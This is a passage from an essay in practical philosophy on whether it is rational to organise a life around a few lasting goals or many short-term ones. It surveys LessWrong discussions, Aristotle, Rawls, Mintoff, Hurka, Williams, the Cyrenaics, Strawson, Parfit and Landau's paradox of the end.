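# Is it rational to pursue a few long-term goals rather than many short-term ones?

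## What the question asks

Practical rationality is the branch of philosophy that studies what people should do, given what they want and believe. Much of it deals with single choices, such as which job to take or whether to buy or rent a house. A less settled part deals with how a person should arrange goals over a life, and in particular whether it makes more sense to pursue a few long-term goals or many short-term ones. Moral philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists have all worked on parts of this problem, usually under other names, such as life plans, prudence and goal pursuit.

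In *Branches of rationality*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Anna Salamon (2011) listed eight skills that a full training in clear thinking ought to cover. The seventh was having goals. She wrote that people in their natural state do not have goals "in any very useful sense", but could acquire them by writing down their aims, measuring progress and making plans. A commenter called Perplexed took her to mean that anyone who lives from day to day is wasting their potential, and asked bluntly what reason there is to think that "a few big goals" make for a better life than many smaller ones.

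Perplexed thought the obvious answer, that goals help people achieve what they care about, was circular. Suppose a woman adopts the goal of writing a history of her town. She then cares about the history, and the goal helps her write it. But this gives her no reason to have adopted the goal, since without it she would not have cared about the book or missed it. Perplexed also said that people with large goals may have to scrap half-finished work when circumstances change, and that they risk becoming megalomaniacs who will use any means to achieve their goals.

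Salamon replied that this was not her point. She meant that people pursue even their everyday goals so badly that their behavior doesn't look like coherent action of any kind, and she gave examples from her own life. She would blurt out a correction even when it spoiled the conversation for both people and damaged a relationship she was trying to build. She would replay her worries on the walk home when she could have enjoyed the walk or thought about something useful. Habits like these serve neither small goals nor large ones. Perplexed accepted the correction and added that a hunter-gatherer who thinks only about the next meal needs to act strategically as much as a philosopher who thinks about the far future.

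The original text supports Salamon. The line that Perplexed called circular is a shortened version of one in her earlier essay *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010). In full, she recommends having goals "in a much more pervasive sense" than telling stories about one's aims, acting the part and feeling glad or disappointed at the outcome. She wants people also to ask what they are trying to achieve, work out how they would know if they had achieved it, look up how others did it, test unfamiliar methods, and put most of their effort into the ones that work. The claim that these habits help people get what they want is not circular, because it is empirical and could turn out false. It also does not favour large goals. One of her examples is people who spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without checking which of their pastimes they actually enjoy.

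Perplexed had misread Salamon, but the question does not depend on the misreading. Someone who pursues small goals with great skill can still ask whether to have larger ones. One other commenter tried to answer, pointing to dangers to humankind that take more than a day's work to reduce. The rest of the discussion moved on to other topics.

### What makes a goal big

A year earlier, participants in another LessWrong thread had variously used "big" to mean endless, important and long. The user cousin_it (2010), in *What big goals do we have?*, called a goal big if further progress on it is always worth having. Eating is not big in this sense, because people stop when they have eaten enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, objected that saving the world and preventing suffering would then fail to qualify, since each has a final state after which there is nothing left to do. Another reader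 observed that even survival can be big, for a person who would strive to raise the chance of lasting a billion years from .999999 to .9999995. Wei Dai, a regular contributor, then asked why anyone's present choices should depend on whether satisfaction will come eventually. cousin_it conceded that they shouldn't, and suggested that the better question was which goals could serve as worthy lifetime projects.

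It helps to separate four things. The *number* of goals is how many a person has at once. The *horizon* is how far ahead she looks when she chooses what to do. *Firmness* is how much it takes to make her reconsider a goal, and *scope* is how much of her life the goal governs. Here are six ways the same woman might spend her thirties.

| Her ten years | Number | Horizon | Firmness | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
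| One project each season (a race, a room to repaint, a language exam) | One at a time | Three months | Firm | Most of her free time |
| Two children, a mortgage, a garden, the cello and a town history, all at once | Many | Ten years or more | Firm for the children, loose for the cello | A part of life each |
| Twenty minutes of Latin every morning | One | Ten years | Firm | Almost nothing |
| Training and establishing herself as a surgeon | One | Ten years | Firm | Nearly everything, down to where she lives |
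| A long novel, which she would drop for a better idea | One | Ten years | Loose | Most of her free time |
| Dinners, repairs and day trips as they come up | Many | Days | Loose | Very little each |

Splitting each of the four roughly in half gives sixteen patterns, but people usually compare only two of them, roughly the surgeon's and the one in the last row. The four are not fully independent. Several goals cannot each govern nearly everything unless they never conflict, so wide scope tends to mean fewer goals. The number of goals also depends on the period over which one counts them. The woman with a project each season has one goal on any given day and forty over the decade.

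An argument about one of the four may not apply to the others. Perplexed's worry about scrapped work is mainly about horizon. The worry about a person who will use any means is mainly about firmness and scope, because a candidate with an election to win next month may be as unscrupulous as someone with a thirty-year plan. Salamon's complaint about ineffectiveness concerns none of the four, since a person can follow any row of the table skilfully or badly.

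### Ends, plans and commitments

Philosophers tend to call goals "ends". A *final end* is something a person pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental end* is something a person pursues because it helps to achieve another end. Either kind can be short-term or long-term. Eating an ice cream on a hot day can be a final end, while working overtime for a decade to pay off a house is an instrumental one.

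People do conflate the two, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with argument. *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, an essay by a member of the LessWrong community, describes strong social pressure there to claim "terminal goals" (the community's term for final ends) and to be working towards something big. The writer could have fitted in by talking that way, but it would have been a lie. This is only one person's testimony, but it gives some reason to suspect that people there presumed big goals were better without anyone having argued for it, and Perplexed was right to ask for the argument.

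A *plan* settles in advance some of what a person will do, so that later choices can build on it. A *life plan* is a revisable plan that governs nearly everything a person does over a large part of life. A *partial plan* fixes some matters now and leaves the details for later. For example, the future surgeon might choose medicine and a city at thirty, but wait to choose a specialty until she has seen a few.

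A *commitment* is a resolve to keep pursuing a goal without reopening the question at every new consideration. It can have conditions. The surgeon can be committed to surgery and still reconsider if she loses the use of a hand, but she doesn't reconsider just because a friend has made law sound interesting. Plans and commitments often come together, but a person can have one without the other. A tourist, for example, may have an itinerary for every day of the week and willingly drop it when it rains.

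The last term is *temporal neutrality*, the principle that when a benefit or harm falls in one's life does not by itself change how much it should count. A benefit worth 10 units that is certain to arrive in twenty years counts for 10, exactly as it would tomorrow. If the chance of getting it is only 60 per cent, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and a neutral person may weigh it at 6, because the reduction comes from the risk and not from the date. Neutrality does not on its own favour long-term goals, since five hundred good weekends spread over ten years also count in full. If they are worth more in total than the book that would have taken up that time, a neutral person with no other reasons chooses the weekends.

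### Rational by which standard?

Calling a pattern of goals rational may mean that it serves the ends a person already has, that it makes their attitudes coherent, or that it makes their life go well. The same pattern can meet one of these standards and fail another.

The means-end standard goes back to David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Nautilus' *It's Not Irrational to Party Like It's 1999* interprets this as a logical point, that people can use reason to work out how to reach an end but not to decide what the end should be. Preferring one flavour of ice cream to another, for example, is neither rational nor irrational. By this standard, there is no general answer to Perplexed's question. Whether a ten-year project is sensible depends on a person's existing ends, and it would be a mistake for someone who wants only pleasant afternoons.

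For single choices, rational choice theory offers a worked-out method for applying the means-end standard. A person learns what they can about the options, weighs their costs, risks and rewards, and takes the one with the greatest expected satisfaction of their preferences. *Rationality over the long term*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, argues that this method does not extend to whole careers. A person can choose well at every step and still end up far from the goal that was supposed to guide them. Large undertakings also change the people who take them on. One of the essay's examples is Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian who became an active opponent of the Nazis and lost his life for it. If someone's ends at forty are partly the product of what they did at thirty, a standard based on "the ends the person already has" needs to specify which time it refers to, and the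 means-end standard does not.

By the coherence standard, a person is rational when their beliefs, choices and other attitudes are consistent with one another. For example, a man is irrational by this standard if he intends to finish his novel this year and believes he can do so only by writing on weekday mornings, but doesn't intend to write then. This is true whatever the novel is worth. But it is not obvious why this kind of consistency matters, as a short introduction to the debate points out (Oxford University Press, 2017).

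It is also hard to get an answer about big goals from coherence, because people can become coherent in opposite ways. The novelist can start getting up early, or he can give up the novel. Wei Dai made a similar point in the thread under Salamon's post, remarking that one sure way to get a coherent agent out of a human being is to take him apart and use the atoms to build something simpler. The real task is to make people coherent without changing their preferences, and nobody has a theory of what an incoherent person's preferences are. Two participants in the thread had each discovered that a wish for status drove much of what they did. One began to seek status openly, as a means to his other aims at work, and found that he got much better at it. The other, Wei Dai, wanted to care about status less, and was not sure that either response was rational. Fewer goals may leave less room for conflict,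 but if that made them more rational, it would be most rational to have no goals at all.

The remaining standard is whether the life goes well for the person who lives it. Keller (2004) shows how much this can differ from achieving your goals. You are better off for achieving the goal of a long and happy life, but if your goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel, you are better off failing. A man who eats the gravel efficiently harms himself, even though he does well by the means-end standard and his attitudes may be perfectly coherent.

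People disagree about what makes a life go well, and the disagreement bears directly on large goals. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame list hedonism, success theories and perfectionism among the candidates. The slides use the example of Susan, whose family and friends only pretend to love her but never let it show, to test hedonism. Hedonists count only the quality of experience, so they think the pretence makes her life no worse. Many people think it does make her life worse, which leads them towards success theories, on which it matters whether one's desires about one's life are actually fulfilled. If a scientist dies happy in the false belief that her life's work succeeded, success theorists think the failure made her life much worse, and hedonists disagree that it made her life worse at all. Perfectionists value the development and exercise of human capacities, so they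 may count her years of skilled work as part of a good life even though her theory was wrong.

John Buchan wrote *The Thirty-Nine Steps* and biographies of Montrose, Cromwell and Augustus. In *First steps in an axiology of goals*, Dorsey is tempted to say that, of all the people he has heard of, Buchan had the life that was best for the person living it. This example is awkward for the view that a good life needs few goals, since Buchan seems to have had many.

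A defender of large goals could also say that they give a life meaning, whatever they do for well-being. Philosophy Now's *The Good Life Paradox* describes an approach on which pleasure adds to well-being but never directly to meaning. Of two equally lazy lives spent on sitcoms and junk food, the more pleasant one seems better for the person living it but is no more meaningful. *The ordinary meaningful life* argues that an extraordinary life has no more meaning than an ordinary one, and discusses the baseball player Ted Williams, who said that all he wanted was for people to call him the greatest hitter who ever lived. If that argument is right, it counts against fame and importance as reasons for a big goal, but not against a long horizon, because many ordinary undertakings, such as raising children, take twenty years.

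These standards have led to three broad views. People who favour organising a life around a few lasting goals appeal mostly to the coherence of the whole life and to what makes it go well. Defenders of short-term goals doubt that a life has to amount to more than its parts, or that a person's distant future should count for so much in present decisions. Philosophers who take a middle position accept long-term goals but hold them less rigidly, with plans that leave much undecided and goals that a person may exchange for others. Michael Bratman, the leading philosopher of planning, has done most to explain how such plans work.

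## The case for organising a life around a few lasting ends

The classic statement of this view comes from Aristotle, who says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that everyone who can live by their own decisions ought to adopt some aim for living well, such as honour, reputation, wealth or education, and look to it in everything they do. He calls it a mark of "great foolishness" not to organise one's life around some goal. The word "ought" is uncertain, since the translators Brad Inwood and Raphael Woolf take it from a marginal note, but the remark about foolishness makes it fairly clear that he was recommending the practice.

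He also tells people to work out which goods make up a good life and which are only necessary for one. A walk after dinner helps keep someone fit, but it isn't what fitness is. In the same way, a person may need money to live well even if having money is no part of living well. Someone who confuses the two may spend decades on the wrong aim.

In *Aristotle vs. Theognis*, Couvalis thinks Aristotle did not mean to recommend the life of a monomaniac, though a quick reading may suggest it. Aristotle says elsewhere that a good human life includes attention to parents, children, a wife and fellow citizens. Couvalis also gives a reason for having an overall aim, since it can change what an experience is worth to the person who has it. An athlete preparing for the Olympic Games can value the pain of training as part of her preparation, when otherwise she would only have suffered from it. Short-term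 aims can do this to some extent, as when a hiker values sore legs as part of the hike, but a person needs a long-term aim to value hardship that lasts for years in this way.

### Rawls's plan of life

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) replaces Aristotle's aim with a plan. He defines what is good for a person by the plan of life that it would be rational for that person to have. A rational plan must be consistent with certain principles of rational choice. It must also be the one the person would choose, from all the plans consistent with those principles, if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences.

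Rawls illustrates his principles of rational choice with a holiday. A traveller can visit Paris or Rome, but not both. If she can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and something else besides, she should go to Paris. Rawls calls this the principle of inclusiveness. If she could do much the same things in either city, but some of them are more likely to work out in Paris, she should again go to Paris. And whatever she wants to do, she should do it in the way that uses the fewest resources. Principles like these rarely settle the choice of a career, because medicine and law, for example, each offer things the other does not. Someone choosing between them has to decide for herself which she wants more.

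A life plan in this sense makes some provision for old age and even for death, but it is less specific about later years, and the person fills in the details as she learns more about the world and her own wants. A thirty-year-old knows that she will want to eat when she is seventy, but she doesn't have to decide what she will eat. If she may later want one of several things and can't yet tell which, Rawls advises her to keep them all open, other things being equal. She can stop deliberating once further thought is no longer worth the time, even if she hasn't found the best possible plan. He accepts that a few lucky people might be happy acting on impulse alone, though he expects that most who tried it would regret it.

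*Rational life plans*, another post on Understanding Society, objects that Rawls treats people's desires as fixed and demands a plan that nobody could improve on. An early passage in the book does describe a rational plan this way. But when Rawls develops the idea, he allows that several plans may be equally good by his principles, and says that people can choose now which desires to have later. Someone who enters a profession, for example, will eventually want many of the things its members want.

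Little of this favours having *few* ends. The principle of inclusiveness tells people to prefer the plan that satisfies more interests, including interests they have not yet acquired. Rawls recognises a possible objection, that people miss nothing by never acquiring those interests, which is close to what Perplexed said about goals in general. One of his two answers is that happiness depends partly on the proportion of one's aims that one achieves. If a man achieves three of his four aims, and then adopts and achieves a fifth, the proportion rises from 3/4 to 4/5. This is a poor argument for ambitious ends, because the easier the extra aim is, the more surely it raises the proportion. Aiming to eat breakfast every day would serve this purpose better than an ambitious aim. And if the new aim has the same 75 per cent chance of success as the old ones, the expected proportion doesn't change.

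Rawls's other answer, the Aristotelian Principle, is better. It holds that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more developed or more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess. The principle does favour long-term ends, because difficult skills take years to learn. It also helps explain why nobody can have very many of them. Rawls remarks that people tie their shoelaces in the simplest way because making a ritual of it would take time from things they would rather do well, whereas a prisoner with nothing else to do might invent one.

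The principle is a claim about psychology, and Rawls supports it mainly with everyday observation and the suggestion that natural selection favoured creatures that fit it. He says it describes a tendency and has exceptions. For example, he imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls thinks that if the man really can't enjoy anything else, counting grass is what is good for him.

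Rawls wants people to plan for the whole of life, but not around a single end. His example of someone with a single end is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that people should prefer health to sickness or a long life to a short one only so far as this helps them to serve God. Rawls says that putting everything below one end "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad", even though it does not strictly break any of his principles.

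### From a day to a life

Rawls says what a rational plan would be like, but someone might still ask why they should make one. The Australian philosopher Joe Mintoff (2009) sets out an argument that begins with ordinary days:

1. People take their everyday aims seriously and believe that achieving them has some value.
2. These aims often conflict. Someone who pursues each of them without thinking about the others, or about later in the day, risks doing badly at all of them. So it is reasonable to decide, in outline and subject to revision, what one most wants from the day.
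3. People also have highest aims, which they do not pursue for the sake of anything further. They take these seriously too, and think them more valuable than the rest.
4. Highest aims are also likely to conflict.
5. So, for the same reasons, it is reasonable to decide, in outline and subject to revision, what one most wants from one's life. To decide this is to adopt a life plan.

Suppose a woman wants to mend her bicycle, see a friend and finish an essay on Saturday. If she starts on the bicycle without thinking about the time, she may miss her friend and still be writing at midnight. If she also wants children and a career in research, she can make the same kind of mistake over twenty years. Mintoff adds that the second mistake would be more foolish, because she has more to lose.

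Several ends can form a single plan if a person pursues each in light of the others. Mintoff illustrates this with an example from another philosopher, Scott MacDonald. A man swims 2 km, cycles 50 km and then runs 10 km. If he does each however he likes, he has only gone for a swim, a ride and a run. But if he wants a fast overall time, he holds back in the water to save energy for the bicycle, and how he does each part depends on the other two. He is then doing a triathlon. In the same way, a father has a single plan with two ends if he decides how far to pursue his career in light of his family's needs, and how much time to give his family in light of his career.

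Unlike the triathlete, who can add up his times, the father has no common unit for measuring his career and his family life. Mintoff replies that people compare things without a common unit every day, and that judges and doctors do so systematically. This seems right, but the father may still find it much harder than the triathlete to tell whether he has struck a good balance.

Mintoff argues that a life with a plan is the most *choiceworthy*, meaning that it is the wiser one to choose beforehand. He does not claim that it is the most *desirable*. An easy-going man might live well without a plan, staying in one town all his life and drifting into a job that suits him, a happy marriage and children he enjoys. So might a woman who takes life as it comes and improvises as gracefully as a good jazz musician. But the man was lucky in his circumstances and the woman in her talent, and most people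 can't count on either. Similarly, roulette isn't a sensible way to provide for retirement, even though a gambler may end up richer than someone who saved.

The step from a day to a life works where the days compete with one another. Consider a man whose highest aims are to swim every morning and to have dinner with friends every evening. He has to plan each day to fit both in, but Tuesday's swim takes nothing away from a swim ten years later. Some things, such as money, do connect his years. If he spends it all at thirty, he may not be able to afford dinner at seventy. So he has a reason to look far ahead, as nearly everyone does, but paying into a pension is an instrumental end and need not take up much of his life.

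The fact that everyone has highest aims doesn't support organising a life around lasting ends. People can't pursue everything for the sake of something else, so some of their aims must have no others above them. But these aims may be small and may not reach far into the future. Mintoff's wording allows for this, since he asks people to reflect on their highest aims "as far into the future as they cover", so someone whose highest aims cover a week need only reflect on that week.

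People also get much more practice at planning days than at planning lives, because they can learn by trial and error how much fits into a Saturday but can't try out a whole life first. Mintoff answers that people can learn from the lives of others, and he limits his claim to those who have real choices and live in a reasonably stable society. How well a long plan survives changes in the world or in the planner's values is a separate question.

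This argument therefore gives someone who already has several long-term ends a strong reason to fit them together, but it gives someone who has none little reason to acquire them. It also gives no reason to have only a few, since many ends can form as unified a plan as a few can.

### What large ends might be worth

To persuade someone content with short-term ends such as swimming and dining, a defender of long-term ends would have to show that long-term ends are better. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka offers a way to do this in *Perfectionism* (1993). Like other perfectionists, he values the exercise of human capacities, including the capacity to form ends and carry them out. He proposes judging the quality of an end by its form rather than its subject. An end is better the further it extends, for example over more years or more people, and the more subordinate ends it organises. He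 treats knowledge similarly, so understanding a general law that explains many facts is better than knowing one isolated fact.

An example shows how the part about subordinate ends could work. Suppose a woman plans to write about her town's mill, church and school, and each study involves four smaller tasks, such as searching an archive. As separate projects, the studies organise four ends each, or 12 altogether. If she instead makes them chapters of a single history of the town, the history organises the three chapters and the 12 tasks, which adds 15. The total rises to 27, although she does almost the same work. Even if she has only a 40 per cent chance of finishing the history, the expected total is 12 + 0.4 × 15 = 18, provided she would complete the three chapters anyway.

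Hurka's proposal thus supports having a few long-term ends at the top, with a great many lesser ends below them. One objection is that it rewards elaborate ends whatever they are about. Rawls's grass-counter could improve his ends by planning a thirty-year survey of every lawn in the county, with a separate scheme for each season. Hurka can reply that the survey would exercise more of the man's abilities than counting at random. That is probably true, but it does not show that he would be spending the thirty years well. Hedonists will care about neither of Hurka's measures unless large ends are also more enjoyable.

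Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, connected people's projects with their reasons to go on living. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he relied on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A man wants to see the dentist next month because, if he is going to be alive, he would prefer not to have toothache. This desire depends on the assumption that he will be alive, so it can't give him a reason to live. But he may also want to finish a symphony or see his daughter grow up, and because these desires don't depend on that assumption, they can give him a reason to stay alive. Williams thought that a person's central projects, which he called ground projects, provide such a reason for much of a life, and that someone who lost them might see no point in continuing.

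This supports having ends that reach into the future, but not having only a few of them. Williams believed that people usually have a network of projects, and that life would lose its meaning only if all or most of them failed. For someone with a single project, one failure would be enough. A person also doesn't need any project that lasts for decades. A woman who always has something she wants to finish by next summer always has a reason to reach next summer, as long as each project begins before the previous one ends. Williams was also critical of life plans. He complained that Rawls pictures a life as a rectangle of fixed size to be filled as well as possible, when a person's projects help determine whether there will be any more of it to fill.

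### Love, surprise and dreariness

Other critics think that planning a life leaves out some of the best things in it. Michael Slote, in *Goods and Virtues* (1983), gave love as an example. People regard love as indispensable to a good life, but they can't fall in love at will and don't usually take steps to bring it about. If so, a wise person seems to have a reason not to live by a plan.

Mintoff replies that people pursue love indirectly all the time, by going on dates, trying to look their best and spending more time with someone they find attractive. Slote himself admitted that anyone who hopes for love will avoid joining the French Foreign Legion. Mintoff also distinguishes between what *motivates* love and what love is *subordinate* to. He gives the example of a girl who eats sweets because she likes them while her father watches. She isn't thinking about her health, but he would stop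 her if the sweets were going to make her ill. In the same way, a woman can love someone for his own sake, without thinking of her plans, and still be ready to end the relationship if she came to see that they were badly matched.

The philosopher Michael Pendlebury objected that people would prefer a passion that grows of its own accord to a well-controlled affair. Mintoff answers that a gardener can prefer trees that grow naturally to trees trained along a lattice, and still take care that they don't overshadow each other. This reply is convincing for most love affairs. It rules out a love for which someone would give up everything without a second thought, but Mintoff accepts this because such a person wouldn't even ask whether the love would ruin them. In any case, love gives a defender of short-term goals little help, because most people who want it hope that it will last.

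The objection from surprise is harder to answer. In *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999), Charles Larmore argued that part of what makes life worth living is "being surprised by a good of which we had no inkling". Nobody can plan such a surprise. Mintoff replies that a person with a plan can still be surprised, and can change the plan if what she discovers is important enough. He also thinks Larmore overrates surprise. If a woman discovers at fifty that she loves science, the science matters more than the delight of discovering it, and she would have been better off finding out at twenty.

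Here Mintoff gives a reason for having few ends that was missing from his argument about days. There are far more good things than anyone has time for, and many are fulfilling only to people who devote years to them. Someone who keeps changing direction gets none of these in any depth. So he recommends experimenting while young and settling down later, even though someone who has settled may discover something late and feel some sadness about a life they will not have. This is a good argument about learning an instrument or about a marriage, but it is weaker for pleasures that don't take years to appreciate, such as a swim in the sea.

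Mintoff may still underrate what Larmore was describing. The ancient Greeks attributed to the poet Theognis the saying that the most pleasant thing is to chance on what one loves. Couvalis argues that getting something wonderful by luck, after taking a risk, brings a particular thrill that no amount of effort can replace. Aristotle could answer that only effort gives people the self-respect of deserving what they have. Couvalis grants that this is an important good, but thinks that a life without the thrill has still lost something, and that people may want two incompatible things. Mintoff doesn't have to deny this, because he claims only that planning is the wiser choice, and the wiser choice can still involve losing something good.

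The last of these objections is that planners are dreary. Slote and Larmore said this about children who plan their careers when they ought to be playing, and Mintoff suspects that many people feel the same about adults. One worry may be that adult planners are too rigid. Mintoff replies that experimenting is a virtue in the young, but commitment matters more in older people. Another may be that planners lack spontaneity. He replies that most people who are only moderately good at a craft lack it too, and they persist because careful work gives better results than thoughtless work. Planning a life may likewise be laborious for people without a gift for it and still be worthwhile.

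Slote also thought that the urge to plan can come from anxiety. In his example, a woman has an academic job without tenure in the city where her husband has a permanent one, and she is tempted to decide now what she will do if she fails to get tenure. If she decides that she would move away for another job, she may begin to withdraw from her husband. If she decides to stay with him, she may put less effort into her work. Mintoff compares the wish to control one's life to a craftsman's wish to control his materials, which nobody considers a weakness. He says the fault is in planning too early. That is a fair answer, but it means accepting that some plans do harm before anyone carries them out. If the woman followed Rawls's advice to keep alternatives open, she would wait.

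### Ways of being a person

Slote and Larmore mostly named good things that a plan leaves out. Holmer Steinfath makes a more general criticism in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life* (2023), where he argues that plans are not what holds a life together. He accepts that modern people need to plan a good deal, and he sees the appeal of planning, since someone who plans is partly the author of her life. But he thinks the kind of person she is matters more. He calls this her "ways of being", which include being just or generous, being a good teacher and being a lover of opera.

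Steinfath gives several reasons why people don't become a certain kind of person, such as a generous one, by planning. A planner deliberates, decides and then acts, whereas someone usually becomes generous little by little, without a moment of decision. A plan to build a house is complete once the house is built, but a generous person is never finished with being generous, because she keeps meeting new situations that call for it. A planner also starts from what she wants now or can predict she will want, whereas becoming generous changes what she wants in ways she can't fully imagine in advance. Steinfath admits that these points don't fit every case, since a person can decide to become a vegetarian overnight.

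He also objects that someone whose life is full of plans is always thinking about the next stage rather than the present, and needs another goal whenever she reaches one. Someone who wants to be a good teacher cares about his pupils' futures, but he can be a good teacher every day without waiting for those futures to arrive.

Steinfath is more persuasive about plans than about lasting ends. Being a good teacher can occupy someone for forty years and influence what he reads, where he lives and how he spends his evenings. This commitment is firm, and it can be as wide in scope as any life plan. So a person can agree with everything Steinfath says about planning and still organise a life around a few lasting commitments. He will need some plans to get his training and find a school, but Steinfath argues that these plans depend on the kind of teacher he is trying to be.

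Aristotle may have had something like this in mind. Steinfath borrows from him the distinction between making something, which is finished when the product exists, and activities done for their own sake. According to Couvalis, Aristotle thought the right aim for a life was virtuous activity, which is of the second kind. A person can keep an aim like that in view in all her actions for fifty years without ever having a schedule for achieving it.

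## The case for living by short-term ends

Nearly all ancient Greek moral philosophers agreed with Aristotle that people should aim at happiness over a whole life. The exception was the Cyrenaic school, founded by Aristippus of Cyrene, a companion of Socrates. His grandson, also called Aristippus, seems to have worked out its main doctrine in the fourth century BCE. Diogenes Laertius, who wrote lives of the philosophers several centuries later, reports that the Cyrenaics thought people should aim at particular pleasures, such as the pleasure of having this drink now. They thought happiness was the sum of a person's particular pleasures, past and future, and was worth choosing only for those pleasures. They found accumulating them most disagreeable, since it meant putting up with pain now for pleasure later.

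One branch of the school, the followers of Anniceris, disagreed with Aristotle. According to Clement of Alexandria, an early Christian writer, they recognised no definite end for life as a whole and said that each action has its own end, the pleasure that results from it. If a man bathes, eats dinner and listens to a flute player, he has had three ends that day, and he doesn't need another that all three serve. Yet *The Annicerean Cyrenaics on Friendship and Habitual Good Will* (Tim O'Keefe, 2017) describes their view that a wise person will endure pain for a friend out of goodwill and love, even though her own pleasure is still the end. They seem to have thought that someone could have lasting attachments without an aim for her whole life.

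### Why the Cyrenaics ignored the future

In an earlier paper, *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern*, O'Keefe (2002) points out that caring only about pleasure doesn't explain why the Cyrenaics ignored the future. If pleasure is good, more of it is better, and someone who wants as much as possible ought to plan. Socrates recommends this in Plato's *Protagoras*, where he says that near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do, and that people should correct for the illusion by measuring. A man who spends all his money on a trip to Las Vegas will probably end up with less pleasure overall, so the Cyrenaics need some further reason for telling him to go.

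Terence Irwin, a historian of ancient philosophy, suggests that the Cyrenaics doubted whether someone remains the same person over time. If the man who comes home poor and ill is somebody else, the man leaving for Las Vegas has no special reason to worry about him. Irwin relies partly on a report that the Cyrenaics would say "I am whitened" when they saw something white, but not "I am walled" when they saw a wall. He infers that they thought people could know simple impressions but not collections of them, such as a wall or a person who exists over many years.

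O'Keefe replies that "walled" was a hostile critic's joke, so we can infer nothing about the Cyrenaics' theory of persons from their failure to talk that way. They also defined happiness as the sum of the pleasures in a lifetime, which makes little sense unless the same person lives through it. Ancient writers loved to report shocking Cyrenaic opinions, so they would hardly have missed this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cyrenaics* also concludes that the school treated each perceiver as a fairly stable being. I think the point about happiness is decisive enough that Irwin's reading needs much better evidence than it has.

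O'Keefe offers two explanations of his own. One is that the Cyrenaics wanted a pleasant life as much as Socrates did but thought that planning for it was self-defeating, because anxious planners enjoy themselves less than people who take whatever pleasure is at hand. This fits a saying of the elder Aristippus that only the present is ours, since the past has perished and the future may never come. But advice against planning is doubtful as a general rule, because people often know roughly how likely a consequence is. Never seeing a dentist, for example, won't make someone's life more pleasant.

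On the other explanation, what is good for a person depends on what she wants at the time. If she wants a particular drink, rather than pleasure in general or a pleasant life, that drink is her end until she wants something else. O'Keefe gives the example of his father, who worried less about the cancer that smoking might give him in ten years than about the corns on his feet. O'Keefe thinks too few texts survive to settle the matter, but he leans towards this explanation.

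Evidence about how planners' lives turn out could refute the Cyrenaics if they thought planning was self-defeating, but not if they thought only present wants matter. In the second case, the man could admit that Las Vegas will ruin him and go anyway because he doesn't care about next year, without making a mistake by his own standard.

### Strawson's episodic people

Some people, including the British philosopher Galen Strawson, say that they do not experience themselves as lasting. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Strawson distinguishes between thinking of oneself as a human being, who has a childhood and will have an old age, and thinking of oneself as an inner self. *Diachronic* people feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, while *Episodic* people have little or no such feeling. Strawson remembers parts of his childhood, but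 he doesn't feel that the self now thinking about it was there.

Strawson uses this distinction to argue against two popular claims, that all people experience their lives as a kind of story and that they ought to, because a good life requires it. He thinks both are false, and that happy-go-lucky lives, in which people see what comes along, are among the best there are. He counts the essayist Michel de Montaigne as Episodic. Montaigne said that he had almost no memory and that he was better at friendship than at anything else.

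Strawson's evidence is his own testimony and his reading of other writers, so it can't show how common Episodic people are. But if even a few people live well without any sense of their lives as stories, a good life doesn't require that sense.

Strawson's account gives only limited support to short-term goals, because Episodic people can still pursue long-term ones. An Episodic woman could study Latin every morning for ten years without feeling that the self who began is the self who now reads Virgil. Strawson himself has worked on free will and consciousness for decades. Episodic people lack one motive for long-term goals, the wish for their lives to have a certain shape, but they may have others, such as wanting to read Virgil.

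### Reasons that come from present aims

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit gives a careful modern defence of the idea that only present wants matter. He compares two theories of what people have reason to do. Under the self-interest theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would make her life as a whole go best for her, while under the *present-aim theory*, she has most reason to do whatever would best achieve what she cares about now. The simplest version of the present-aim theory uses the aims she actually has, and another uses the aims she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit favoured a critical version, which adds that some aims may be irrational and that others may be ones everyone ought to have.

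Parfit's main argument is that the self-interest theory treats other people and other times differently without good reason. Its defenders think it reasonable to ask, "Why should I give something up just because *other people* will gain more?" but not, "Why should I give something up *now* just because I will gain more later?" If reasons can depend on who a person is, perhaps they can also depend on what time it is. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had noticed the same difficulty a century earlier, although he continued to believe in prudence.

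A present aim can be a long-term one. If a woman cares now about there being a good history of her town, the present-aim theory gives her a reason to spend ten years writing it. The theory may even support more devotion to a long project than prudence would. On this theory, a stone carver who cares more about finishing a cathedral door than about his health at seventy has most reason to keep carving, though he would be better off resting. But the simple version of the theory doesn't require anyone to have long-term goals. If the woman's neighbour cares only about sailing this summer, it gives him no reason to take up a ten-year project. And someone whose values change partway through a long project may lose her reason to continue it.

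The critical version could require more if everyone ought to care about their own future. Parfit's theory allows for this claim but doesn't establish it, so the claim needs a separate argument.

### Do goals defeat themselves?

Another argument against long-term goals is that people lose something by achieving them. Landau (1995) begins *The Paradox of the End* by observing that people feel happier as they approach a goal, but sometimes feel empty when they reach it. He quotes Robert Louis Stevenson: "To travel hopefully is a better thing than to arrive."

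If reaching a goal would end the sense of purpose someone gets from pursuing it, she has a reason not to reach it. But if she stops trying, she loses that sense of purpose at once. She therefore seems to have reason both to try and not to try. She may conclude that she really wanted the pursuit, and that the goal was only a pretext for it. But then she can't take the goal seriously, and the pursuit loses its point as well.

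Landau illustrates this by changing the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a hill forever, and it rolled back down each time. In the new version, the rock one day stays at the top. Sisyphus is delighted, and he sleeps, rests and enjoys the view. Then he becomes restless, and eventually he pushes the rock down himself and starts again.

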